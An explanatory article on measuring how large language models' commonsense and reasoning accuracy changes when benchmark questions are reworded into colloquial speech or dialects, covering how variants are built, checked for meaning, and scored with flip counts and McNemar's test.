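# Colloquial versus standard language as a test of commonsense reasoning in large language models

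## What is being compared when the same question is asked in standard and in colloquial language?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well these models reason. Most benchmarks use standard language, the kind found in schoolbooks and newspapers, although most people talk less formally. Some researchers therefore reword the questions the way people talk, keep the answers the same, and compare how many the model gets right in each version.

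A typical question comes from COPA, a set of 1,000 English items on everyday cause and effect. Gordon, in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, gives a sample whose premise is "The man broke his toe." The task is to choose the likelier cause: he got a hole in his sock, or he dropped a hammer on his foot. Here is a colloquial rewording, made up for illustration and not part of any dataset:

> This guy busted his toe. How come? Either he got a hole in his sock, or he went and dropped a hammer on his foot.

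The hammer is the right answer both times.

Researchers call such pairs parallel items. Lin, Mao and colleagues hired speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to rewrite questions from existing benchmarks for ReDial, a published collection of 1,216 such pairs (*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, 2024). In one pair, the standard version lists six steps for a first fishing trip, with their durations: drive to the store (10 minutes), compare fishing poles (30), buy a pole (5), buy bait (5), drive to a lake (20), and rent a boat (15). It then gives rules for which steps must come before others, and the task is to find the shortest possible time. The AAVE version introduces the trip with "If you finna go fish", lists buying the pole as "Cop a fishing pole", and gives the first ordering rule as "You gotta deal with 1 before hittin'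 the 2." The numbers and ordering rules are the same. Since one person can buy the bait while another buys the pole, the answer to both versions is 10 + 30 + 5 + 20 + 15 = 80 minutes. The problem requires planning and arithmetic more than common sense, but the comparison works the same way as in the broken toe example.

### Standard, colloquial, dialect, register

Standard language is the variety codified in dictionaries and grammar books. Schools, the press and most benchmarks use it. Colloquial language is the informal variety that people use in everyday conversation. A dialect belongs to a region or a social group and has its own words, sounds and grammar. Register is how a person's language varies with the situation, for example between writing a job application and talking at a bus stop.

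Dialect depends on who is speaking, while register depends on the occasion. They are easy to confuse because a rewriter often changes both at once. AAVE has formal and casual registers like any other variety, so a logic puzzle could be written in formal AAVE. ReDial's logic sample opens with "Aight, check this", which is casual as well as AAVE. If a model gets it wrong, the cause may be the dialect's grammar, the casual register, or both.

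Colloquial varieties also differ in how far they are from the standard. Casual spoken English has contractions, fillers and half-finished sentences, but mostly the same grammar as standard English. AAVE has its own grammatical rules. Another ReDial item includes "John been raisin' money", which has no "has", and "He done ask the school", where "done" marks a completed action. Jakartan Indonesian is both a city dialect and the colloquial form that the city's residents use every day. Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues (2023) wrote 559 COPA-style items in standard Indonesian for *COPAL-ID* and then paraphrased each into Jakartan. The two versions have very little wording in common, with a score of 3.98 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

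Some dialects differ from the standard language as much as a neighbouring language does. *Data-Augmentation-Based Dialectal Adaptation for LLMs* (Faisal and Anastasopoulos, 2024) includes a COPA item about a girl who finds a bug in her cereal and loses her appetite. In standard Croatian it is "Djevojka je pronašla kukca u žitaricama. Izgubila je apetit." In Chakavian, a dialect of the northern Adriatic, it is "Mlada je našla neko blago va žitaricah. Je zgubila tiek." Only the auxiliary "je" is spelled the same in both. A result for Chakavian is therefore poor evidence about casual English, and vice versa.

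A community is diglossic when it writes one variety of a language and speaks another, as Arabic speakers do. Nobody in such a community speaks the standard at home, so a benchmark in the standard leaves out the everyday speech of the entire population.

### What commonsense questions test

Common sense here means the background knowledge that people rely on without stating it, such as how objects behave, what usually follows what, and what other people want and believe. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) illustrates it with a man who loses his balance on a ladder and then either falls off or climbs up. The premise logically implies neither outcome, but people readily choose the fall. COPA items ask only which alternative is more plausible, so the answer key rests on human agreement. Two raters disagreed on only 26 of the original 1,000 items, and those were replaced.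 Humans score about 99%, while the best systems of 2012 scored 60–65%.

Other benchmarks vary the format, and with it the score that blind guessing earns.

| Format | What the model has to choose | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | the likelier cause or effect of an event | 50% (2 options) |
| PIQA | the physically sensible way to reach a goal | 50% (2 options) |
| HellaSwag | the ending that best continues a short passage | 25% (4 options) |
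| Story pairs, as in TRIP | the story that could happen, against one that could not | 50% (2 options) |

The significance of a drop in accuracy depends on the chance level. A fall from 60% to 50% leaves a model at chance on COPA, which has two answer options per question, but at twice chance on HellaSwag, which has four.

A high score on these benchmarks is weaker evidence of common sense than the name suggests. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to raise this concern. It examined BERT, a 2018 Google model that had come close to human scores on SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor. When the passage that the endings were supposed to continue was deleted, BERT's accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%, because the wrong endings, which another program had written, were recognisable by style. The paper concluded that BERT behaved like a "rapid surface learner",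 and that its performance dropped sharply when the distribution of language shifted even slightly. The HellaSwag benchmark was an attempt to produce wrong endings without such stylistic clues.

Models can answer some HellaSwag questions correctly from the answer options alone. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the question text from HellaSwag and found that about 68% of model predictions stayed the same. All ten of their models answered the same 18% of questions correctly without seeing the question. Many wrong endings are bad text (one recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats"), and a model can reject them for that reason alone. PIQA has a similar weakness. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4% on it with the questions and 77.1% without. On WinoGrande, a set of ambiguous-pronoun puzzles with two options, the same model fell to chance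 without the questions, as it should.

If a model chooses the HellaSwag ending that reads most like well-edited prose, rewording only the passage in colloquial language may hardly change its answers, which would look like robustness. Rewording all four endings would remove the polish that distinguished the correct one, so accuracy may fall even though the model never did much reasoning about the passage.

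Commonsense benchmark scores may also fail to predict performance on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open-weight models on HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and Social IQA (questions about people's motives and reactions), and on eight other tasks that need unstated knowledge. Commonsense scores helped to predict how models from an unseen family would do on TRIP and on questions about characters with false beliefs, but not on sarcasm. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, no individual correlation remained statistically significant, though 23 models is a small sample for that many controls. The models come from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so the finding may not apply to the strongest systems of 2026.

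WinoWhat paraphrases WinoGrande without using dialect or slang, yet the models tested ranked noticeably differently on it than on the original. Since plain rewording can change which model looks better, a study of colloquial language has to show that the drop in performance it finds is larger than paraphrasing alone would cause.

None of this invalidates the comparison, because a parallel-item test compares the same model's performance on two versions of the same questions and does not need COPA to measure common sense in general. But it does limit how the result can be worded. The data can support the claim that "accuracy on COPA items fell by five points", but "the model has less common sense in dialect" is a much broader claim.

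### How a model reads a question and gives an answer

A model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Common words in standard spelling usually take one token each. An unusual spelling such as "hittin'" may break into several, and that sequence appears less often in the model's training data.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. At each token the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next, given everything before it. For a text of N tokens,

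perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, had an average perplexity of 9.4 on the standard half of ReDial and 17.5 on the AAVE half.

Perplexity can also decide which answer counts as the model's choice. Researchers either show the model all the options and have it write a number or letter, or they append each option to the question in turn and compute the average log-probability of the tokens. In the second method, the option with the highest average, and so the lowest perplexity, counts as the model's choice. An odd spelling in the correct option then lowers its score directly, whether or not the model understands it. Two studies of the same dialect can therefore disagree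 only because they used different methods.

In few-shot prompting, the researcher puts a handful of solved examples before the real question; zero-shot prompting leaves them out. Faisal and Anastasopoulos found that four solved "cause" examples before a "cause" question worked slightly better than two of each kind. Fine-tuning trains the model further on example questions and changes its internal weights, either all of them or a small added set. A model fine-tuned on dialect items may have learned the dialect from them, so its score measures something different from the score of a model without that training.

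Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. An instruction like "Let's think step by step" can prompt it, and OpenAI trained its 2024 model o1 to produce it without being asked. When a question is in dialect, the model can use this reasoning to restate the problem in more familiar words, though it may do so incorrectly.

### The reasoning behind the test

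If two questions mean the same thing, they have the same answer, and a system that works from the meaning should respond to both alike. Testers of software and language models check this with an invariance test, in which they change the input in a way that should not matter and see whether the output changes. Lin and colleagues place dialect rewording under "semantic robustness", meaning stability under changes that preserve meaning.

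An invariance test checks only whether a model gives the same answer to both versions of a question, so it needs no answer key. A model can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice. Most studies of colloquial language therefore report accuracy on each version, which records errors as well as inconsistency.

The argument holds only if the rewording keeps the meaning and the reader knows both varieties. A person who has never heard AAVE may fail an AAVE question without being any worse at reasoning. It seems fair to expect readers who know both varieties to do equally well on each. Wibowo and colleagues gave their items to people familiar with Jakartan culture, who scored 95.00% on the standard versions and 95.62% on the colloquial ones.

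Similar scores in standard and colloquial language are limited evidence of commonsense reasoning, since a model that answers HellaSwag questions without using the passage will give the same answers however the passage is reworded. A gap between the scores is more informative, but it has several possible causes: the model may have misread a word, lost track of a step, or never worked from the meaning at all. Researchers need to separate these causes to tell whether the gap reflects pattern matching.

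People run the test either to assess fairness or to diagnose how models arrive at their answers, and these purposes call for different tests. The fairness concern is that speakers of a dialect may get worse help from the same product, or have to switch into standard language to get its full benefit. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate of around 33 million speakers for AAVE alone. A fairness test should use whatever real speakers would type, with slang, fillers and dialect grammar mixed together, and any gap counts against the model, whatever the cause. A diagnostic test should change one feature at a time and hold everything else constant, because if a rewrite changes twenty things at once, researchers can't tell which of them caused the error.

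## How are colloquial versions made, and how do researchers check that they ask the same question?

A model may get a colloquial question wrong because it misinterpreted the wording or because the rewording changed what the question asks. In the second case, the model's answer could be right for the question it received but still count as an error. A test that compares standard and colloquial versions of the same questions therefore depends on how well the rewriting preserves their meaning. To produce the colloquial versions, researchers have used native speakers, programs that apply grammar rules, language models, and machine translation that people then correct.

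### Native speakers rewrite the questions

For COPAL-ID, Wibowo and colleagues had five Indonesians who know Jakarta well write about 110 items each in standard Indonesian. Two of the other writers then answered each item with the options shuffled and without the answer key. If either chose wrongly or objected, all five discussed whether to keep the item. The original writer also paraphrased each item in Jakartan Indonesian, and a peer checked that the meaning was the same and that Jakartans would really say it. If the peer objected, the writer revised the item until both agreed.

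The original writer of an item knows what its answer depends on, but another paraphraser could miss it. In one item, thieves have broken into a neighbour's house. The right answer is that he can only "gigit jari", literally "bite his fingers", an idiom for being helpless. The wrong answer is that he actually bit his finger. A paraphraser who missed the idiom could replace it and leave the item with no right answer. About a fifth of the items (106 of 559) depend on idioms, double meanings and the like.

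Lin and colleagues took ReDial's questions from seven existing benchmarks and hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite them, giving the programming questions to those with a background in computer science. The rewriters had to keep every number, logical condition and technical detail, and they edited each other's work to make it sound natural. People who do not speak AAVE then checked that the essential information was still there. OpenAI's GPT-4o also compared the rewrites with the originals, and people reviewed whatever it flagged. The AAVE speakers revised faulty items until everything passed.

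A checker who doesn't speak AAVE can easily see whether the rewrite kept "10 minutes", but will find the grammar harder to check. Someone who doesn't know how AAVE uses "done", for example, can't tell whether the rewriter used it correctly. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that many English speakers have trouble understanding AAVE.

Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, applied the method to several dialects at once. For their benchmark, VialectBench, people from six regions rewrote 400 standard Vietnamese questions, which gave 2,400 variants. To qualify, candidates had to keep the meaning in at least 90% of their trial rewrites. The writers reworded only the part that poses the task, such as the question about a passage, and left the passage itself in standard Vietnamese. The team picked questions rich in words that vary by region, so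 the variants probably contain more dialect than an average message would.

Native rewriting is slow and expensive, and it brings individual rewriters' habits into the data. For *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (2026), Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri had one native speaker per dialect rewrite about 5,000 test items. The Central Basque version differed more from the standard than the Western one did, averaging 24.7 single-character edits per sentence against 15.6, although dialectologists regard Western Basque as the more peripheral dialect. The Central rewriter had often changed the word order, while the Western rewriter had mostly kept it. If a model did worse on the Central version, the cause might be one person's preferred word order.

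### A program applies grammar rules

Converting text by rule costs much less once somebody has written the rules. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) has 189 rules covering 50 English dialects. They are based on grammatical features from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), in which professional linguists record which features occur in each variety and how common they are.

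The program first labels each word's part of speech and grammatical role. Each rule then changes any sentence that matches its pattern. For example, the rule for the "give" passive in Colloquial Singapore English applies to passive sentences that name who did the action. It keeps the subject, inserts "give", adds the doer, and ends with the verb in its base form. "The man was bitten by the dog" becomes "The man give the dog bite" (the sentence is made up for illustration). A Singaporean reader still knows that the dog did the biting, but someone unfamiliar with the construction may think the man bit the dog. Only a person who knows the dialect can therefore check such an item.

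Many rules are simpler, such as one that turns "He speaks English" into "He speak English". Another group drops forms of "be", so "She is always studying" would become "She always studying". Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *EnDive*, object that rules miss features that depend on context, such as AAVE's habitual "be". "She be studying" means that she studies regularly, so a program has to determine whether an activity is a habit to use the form correctly.

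The program uses the atlas's ratings to set how often it applies each rule. It always applies an obligatory feature, applies a moderately common one 60% of the time and a rare one 30% of the time, and never applies a feature that linguists have not found in the dialect. The "give" passive, for instance, is rare in Philippine English, so the program applies it 30% of the time in that dialect. How many of the possible features appear in a question therefore depends on chance. If a sentence has room for three features with a 60% chance each, and the program applies each one independently, all three appear 22% of the time and none appear 6% of the time.

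Many projects treat the atlas's ratings as ground truth, but the ratings are open to doubt. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) asked native speakers, most of them linguists, to rate the features again. Their ratings of what users write matched the atlas for only 34% of features. Part of the mismatch may come from different boundaries, since the atlas has entries for regions such as Southwest England, while the new raters judged British English as a whole.

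Ziems and colleagues tested their rules on 72 native speakers of ten dialects, who marked ungrammatical changes in about 19,000 sentence pairs. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to score, 90 were right at least 85% of the time. Whole questions were less reliable because errors accumulate. If a question has eight changes and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that it has no errors is about 66%. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the altered questions in Chicano English but only 66.1% in Indian English, where the program makes more changes per question. They then rephrased the faulty questions or removed the errors, which made the final test sets more reliable than the program's raw output.

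The program altered only 21.6% of the 7,983 questions in the Chicano set, compared with 85.4% for Indian English. A five-point drop on the altered Chicano questions would lower the score for the whole set by about one point.

Rules are better than human rewriting for diagnosis because a researcher can switch on one feature at a time. But they leave out vocabulary. Multi-VALUE covers grammar, so it would not produce a phrase like "cop a fishing pole."

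### A language model converts the text

Language models can change vocabulary and grammar together, at little cost. For EnDive, Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite questions from 12 datasets, including 500 COPA items, into five English dialects, giving it three example sentences from the atlas for each dialect. They then discarded rewrites that were too close to the original, which they defined as a BLEU score above 0.7 (70 on the 0-to-100 scale used for COPAL-ID).

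This filter makes the benchmark harder by removing sentences that a dialect speaker would hardly change. It also tends to keep botched rewrites, because a sentence that has lost its meaning usually shares few word sequences with the original. A gap measured on the remaining sentences therefore reflects heavily altered text and probably overstates the loss on everyday messages.

In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues controlled the rewriting more tightly. They had GPT-4 write a guideline for each linguistic feature, explaining how to tell whether the feature fits a sentence and how to apply it. Gemma 2 27B then applied the features one at a time, and Llama 3.3 70B compared the sentence's meaning before and after each change. They kept only the changes that passed this check. They converted six benchmarks into 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learner English this way, with about two changes per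 item.

Two of their own examples show that the colloquial versions vary in quality. "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank" is odd but leaves the arithmetic problem intact. In another problem, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert". A patient reader might recover the comparison, but a model's failure to do so would not clearly show poor reasoning.

In *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) built BasPhyCo, a set of physical commonsense stories, from 356 five-sentence Italian stories, some plausible and some impossible. They translated the stories into standard Basque by hand, and two linguists adapted names and other local details. Latxa, a model trained on Basque, then converted the standard Basque into Western Basque.

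An impossible story differs from its plausible counterpart only in one replaced sentence or in the order of two sentences. If Latxa converted a shared sentence differently in the two versions, that difference could serve as a clue. The prompt therefore told Latxa to convert identical sentences the same way. But the solved example in that prompt breaks this rule. For the sentence about answering messages, it uses the Western verb form "dauz" in one story and the standard "ditu" in another.

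A linguist who is a native speaker inspected the output and found a few invented words, such as "totame" for "tomate" (tomato) and "mobillora" for "mugikorra" (phone). Some nouns had an extra ending that marks the doer of an action on something, as in a sentence about a technician who has not arrived yet, where nothing is acted on. Some verbs were singular although their nouns were plural. These endings help a Basque reader work out who did what, so a mistake in them can do more harm than a misspelling like "totame". Bengoetxea and colleagues mention manual post-editing in their conclusion but describe only an inspection when explaining their method, so it is unclear how many of these errors they corrected.

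The gap on BasPhyCo may also partly reflect differences in text quality, because people produced the standard text and a model produced the dialect text. Any clumsy wording introduced in the conversion would lower the dialect score.

### People correct a machine translation

Correcting a machine-translated draft is quicker than writing from scratch, so a team can produce far more data. Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2025) made the seven dialect datasets in *AraDiCE* by having people edit machine translations. They produced about 45,000 samples this way, compared with ReDial's 1,216 pairs. Altakrori, Habash and colleagues used a slower method for a similar purpose in *DialectalArabicMMLU*, where people translated and adapted 3,000 question-answer pairs into five Arabic dialects by hand.

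In post-editing, an editor starts from the machine's sentence and fixes what is wrong, but has little reason to replace a phrase that is merely stiffer than what people say. The result will probably follow the original closely and contain less dialect than a fresh rewrite, which could make the accuracy gap too small. Errors that the editor misses could make the gap too large.

### Did the meaning survive?

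Several papers report how much the variants differ from the originals, but these figures don't show whether the two versions ask the same question. COPAL-ID's BLEU score of 3.98 shows only that the wording changed, since a collection of unrelated sentences would also score close to zero. Deleting the word "not" from a long question would hardly lower the score, though it could reverse the answer. The VialectBench rewrites have on average twice the perplexity of their originals and almost exactly the same length, but neither measure shows whether the meaning is the same.

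Asking reviewers is better. Two of them judged each VialectBench rewrite, with these results:

| What the reviewers judged | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep the meaning? | 72.1% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Is it authentic dialect? | 58.4% | 36.6% | 5.0% |
| Does it follow the guidelines? | 76.2% | 22.3% | 1.5% |

The 6.5% of rewrites that failed on meaning comes to about 156 of the 2,400 that reviewers rated. The finished benchmark also contains 2,400, so nobody removed any. Tran and colleagues mention "adjudication" but don't report repairing the failed rewrites, though they may have done so after the rating.

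This matters because the accuracy gap is small. Ten models scored an average of 62.2% on the standard Vietnamese questions and 2.8 points lower on the dialect versions. The 6.5% of rewrites that failed could lower the average by at most 0.065 × 62.2 = 4.0 points, if the models got all of them wrong. But models can still guess, and blind guessing would get roughly 18% right across the four tasks, assuming that the multiple-choice questions have four options. If the models fell to that level on the failed rewrites, they would lose 0.065 × (62.2 − 18) = 2.9 points. Meaning loss could therefore account for the entire gap, even without counting the rewrites that kept only part of the meaning.

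Broken questions probably account for less of the gap than that. A question whose meaning has changed should lower the scores of strong and weak models alike. GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the strongest of the ten, scored 77.8% on the standard questions, so by the same calculation it should have lost 3.9 points, but it lost about 1.0. If broken questions lowered the other models' scores by no more than that, they explain at most about a third of the gap. This estimate is rough, because GPT-4o may have worked out the intended question from the passage, and smaller models may be worse at that.

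The models lost 6.2 points on the dialect group around Hue and gained slightly on the northern one, but Tran and colleagues do not break down the meaning ratings by dialect. If the failed rewrites are concentrated in the Hue group, part of that drop is due to poor rewriting rather than the difficulty of the dialect. Scoring the models again without the 156 failed items would help to settle the question and would take almost no work.

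Some teams use a language model to judge whether a rewritten question keeps its original meaning. Lee and colleagues tested their checker against human judgements and found a precision of 83.6%, so about one in six of the changes it approved had altered the meaning. On the learner-English versions of WinoGrande, which has two options per question, all seven models averaged below 50%, the score expected from random guessing. This suggests that either many items no longer match their answer key or the scoring failed to recognise valid answers.

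EnDive's design is more circular, because GPT-4o wrote the rewrites, rated their fluency, helped to judge whether they were better than Multi-VALUE's, and was then one of the five models tested on them. Native speakers also rated a sample of 120 rewrites, giving average scores of at least 6.02 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality, but that is a small sample for 12 datasets in five dialects.

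The most direct check is to have people answer both versions. Wibowo and colleagues did this with people who had not helped write COPAL-ID, and the colloquial score was slightly higher. With 559 items and two people answering each version, chance could shift the difference by about two points either way, so this comparison would not reveal a few damaged items. It would probably reveal damage on the scale of VialectBench, because the human score would have fallen by about three points if 6.5% of the colloquial items could be answered only by guessing. This makes COPAL-ID the best-checked of these sets for meaning.

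### Would anyone say it like that?

A variant can keep the original meaning and still be something no speaker would write. Errors on such text are weak evidence that a product works badly for dialect speakers.

Oh and colleagues compared their DialectLLM conversions with those of Trans-EnV. For each of six English dialects, three native speakers read short dialogues in both versions and chose the one closer to how a user would really write. They preferred the DialectLLM version in about 99% of cases. In an example meant to be Irish, Trans-EnV turned "Do you have any tips" into "Thou have any tips", which the Irish annotators flagged as archaic. The DialectLLM version used "What tips ye have" and also changed "linen closet" to "hot press", the Irish term.

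Some of the faults affected meaning as well as style. A guideline written by a language model illustrated one tense rule by turning "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum", accidentally dropping "yesterday". Models that followed the example also deleted expressions of time, turning "It rained on Monday" into "It has rained". In a question about the order of events, this could remove the fact that the answer depends on.

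The 99% is striking, but it only measures how natural the judges found one machine-made version compared with another. They did not compare either version with text by a native speaker, and they were not asked whether the dialogue still had the same meaning.

The later evaluation of the Basque conversion has a similar scope. Bengoetxea and colleagues showed two native speakers of Western Basque 540 pairs of sentences and asked which sentence in each pair was more Western. The sentences came from the standard text, the original conversion, which allowed non-standard spelling, and a new conversion that did not. The two speakers agreed substantially (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71), and neither ever judged a standard sentence more Western. They judged the original conversion slightly more Western than the new one, so some of its dialect character lies in the spelling.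 Latxa had left some sentences unchanged, such as "Koldo esnatu da" ("Koldo has woken up"), and the speakers noticed errors without being asked to.

So the converted text is recognisably Western. This design could not test whether the text keeps the same meaning, because a sentence could be paired with any sentence from another version, not only its own counterpart.

Rewrites by native speakers can also sound unnatural. In VialectBench, reviewers accepted only 58.4% of the rewrites as fully authentic, although people from the regions had written them. Most of the six dialect groups cover more than one province, and a phrase that is normal in one province may sound foreign in another. Unnatural text does not always make a test harder. On ReDial's questions, AAVE generated by rules lowered models' scores less than AAVE written by people.

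### Translating old questions or writing new ones

All these methods start from an existing question, often an American one. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) reject that starting point in *Mizan*, a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, arguing that a translated item "measures the translator's output rather than the speaker's language" and brings the culture of the original with it. Wibowo and colleagues similarly point out that an American will connect a chanting crowd with the Super Bowl, whereas in Japan the natural link is the summer baseball tournament at Koshien.

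The objection about culture applies less to the accuracy gap than to the scores themselves. If both versions of a question mention the Super Bowl, a model with little information about American football will do worse on both, and the difference between them still reflects the wording. Unnatural phrasing is a more serious problem because it may affect one version more than the other.

Native speakers wrote Mizan's 340 items, and every item went through a second review. Writing from scratch let the team discard questions that had no single right answer. For example, they dropped a question about where the Tigris and Euphrates meet, because the traditional answer is Qurna but the meeting point has shifted towards Karmat Ali, so both answers are defensible. The team also had to choose spellings, because Iraqi Arabic has no standard orthography, and users may well spell the same words differently.

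Mizan's 265 Iraqi items and 75 standard Arabic items are different questions, not paired versions of the same ones. The gap of 14 to 18 points that Mizan reports for each model therefore mixes the effect of dialect with differences in subject and difficulty. An Iraqi item may be harder because of its wording, or because its subject appears in few models' training data.

COPAL-ID avoids this by combining the two approaches, with new items in standard Indonesian and a paraphrase of each. But it is small, and its items require local knowledge as well as reasoning. In one, a man updates his "KK", and the likely cause is that he has just married. If a model can't identify a KK as the official list of a household's members, it will have to guess in both versions, and researchers then learn little about dialect from the item.

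## How should the accuracy gap be measured?

Wibowo and colleagues tested GPT-4 on COPAL-ID in September 2023. It answered 92.13% of the items correctly in standard Indonesian and 91.06% in Jakartan. BLOOMZ-7B, an open multilingual model from 2022, scored 66.91% and 58.68%. Such differences are usually measured by the absolute gap, which is accuracy on the standard versions minus accuracy on the variants. The gap is 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4 and 8.2 for BLOOMZ.

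The absolute gap ignores where the model started, so some researchers divide it by the standard score. *AgentPerturb* (2026), a test of how well AI agents cope with disturbances, uses this relative gap. It helps little with COPAL-ID, because a model that knows nothing still scores about 50% there. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) subtracts the chance level c from both scores first:

share of above-chance accuracy retained = (variant score − c) / (standard score − c)

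BLOOMZ kept (58.68 − 50) / (66.91 − 50), or 51%, of its above-chance accuracy when the wording was colloquial. The table compares the measures for four of the models that Wibowo and colleagues tested.

| Model | Standard | Colloquial | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLM-7B | 73.21% | 64.11% | 9.1 points | 12% | 39% |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 66.91% | 58.68% | 8.2 points | 12% | 49% |
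| Llama-2-7B | 57.96% | 54.29% | 3.7 points | 6% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 92.13% | 91.06% | 1.1 points | 1% | 3% |

Llama 2 has a much smaller absolute gap than SeaLLM, a model built for South-East Asian languages, but it started only eight points above chance and lost nearly half of that. This chance-corrected share is unreliable for models that score this close to chance. If luck moved Llama 2's gap by two points, the share lost would move by 25 percentage points. Readers can calculate any of these measures if a paper reports both raw scores and the chance level.

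### Flips and McNemar's test

A harmful flip is a question that the model answers correctly in the standard version but wrongly in the variant. A helpful flip is the reverse. The absolute gap equals the number of harmful flips minus the number of helpful ones, divided by the number of questions, so the gap can be small even when many answers change.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra et al., 2024) proposed counting flips, the answers that change from right to wrong or back when a model is compressed to save memory. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) later examined 1,707 comparisons of this kind. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) found a similar effect from paraphrasing. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly,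 but the share of answers that flipped reached more than 23%.

Flip counts are also needed to test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. COPAL-ID has 559 items, so BLOOMZ's drop is a net loss of 46 correct answers (374 to 328) and GPT-4's is a net loss of 6 (515 to 509). The published scores don't include flip counts, so the counts below are invented to match those net losses.

| | Harmful flips (b) | Helpful flips (c) | Net loss | (b − c)² / (b + c) |
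|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-7B | 76 | 30 | 46 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 1.8 |

The last column is the statistic from McNemar's test, which is designed for pairs of right-or-wrong answers. The test ignores items that the model got right both times or wrong both times, because they don't show which version is harder. If the wording made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It would reach 20 less than once in 100,000 tries, but it would reach 1.8 about 18% of the time.

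Some studies, including *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), use a slightly stricter version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. This version gives 19.1 and 1.25. When there are few flips, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better. Twenty tosses of a fair coin split 13 to 7, or more unevenly, 26% of the time.

For BLOOMZ, the statistic is above the threshold whatever the real flip counts are. It got 185 standard items wrong, so it had at most 185 helpful flips and 231 harmful ones, and even those counts would give a statistic of 5.1. For GPT-4, the same reasoning allows anything from 0.4 to 6.0, so we can't tell from the published scores whether colloquial wording affected it.

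Pairing each standard item with its colloquial version makes smaller accuracy gaps detectable. An ordinary comparison of two percentages treats the items as two unrelated sets of questions, so it counts differences in difficulty between the sets as noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the difference needed for significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When models solve about half the problems, it is about 11 points for an unpaired comparison and about 8 for a paired one.

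A study that runs many significance tests will get some false positives. VialectBench tests ten models on six dialects and four tasks, which gives 240 accuracy gaps, each based on about 100 questions. Around 12 of these gaps would be statistically significant at the 5% level even if dialect had no effect. Researchers can use a stricter threshold to compensate. The 2,400 variants are also not independent pieces of evidence, because they come from only 400 questions, and a question that is hard in one dialect is probably hard in another.

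### Counting only the questions the model got right

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to convert three English benchmarks into six dialects. They tested Google's Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They compared accuracy on all the converted questions, and then on only those the model had answered correctly in standard English. They put more weight on the second comparison, because a question that a model can answer in standard English but not in dialect is a clear loss of service.

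The two comparisons give very different results. These are the changes for Singaporean English on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options:

| Model | All altered questions | Only those answered correctly in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.0 points | −21.6 points |
| Mistral 7B | −2.8 points | −10.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.8 points | −11.2 points |

The second comparison includes only questions the model answered correctly in standard language, so the standard score is always 100% and the dialect score can only be equal or lower. This excludes helpful flips, where the model gets the standard version wrong but the dialect version right. A program that picked one of the four options at random each time would appear to lose 75 points on average, even though dialect has no effect on it.

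Gemma 2B's standard score on MMLU was 34.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If it knew some answers and guessed evenly at the rest, about 64% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and it could easily lose 21.6% of its correct answers without missing a question it knew. Pan and colleagues' figures imply that, with the Singaporean wording, Gemma lost about 855 correct answers and gained about 860. GPT-4o-mini lost about 930 and gained about 600, a real net loss but only about a third as large as the second comparison suggests. The reduction of up to 20% reported in the abstract evidently comes from the second comparison.

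The selected questions are still useful for showing how unstable a model's answers are. To measure a loss with them fairly, researchers could select the questions in one run and score both versions in a new run, so that the model can also miss the standard English versions of questions it first got right by luck. If a model gives the same answers in every run, they could select the questions using a standard-language paraphrase instead.

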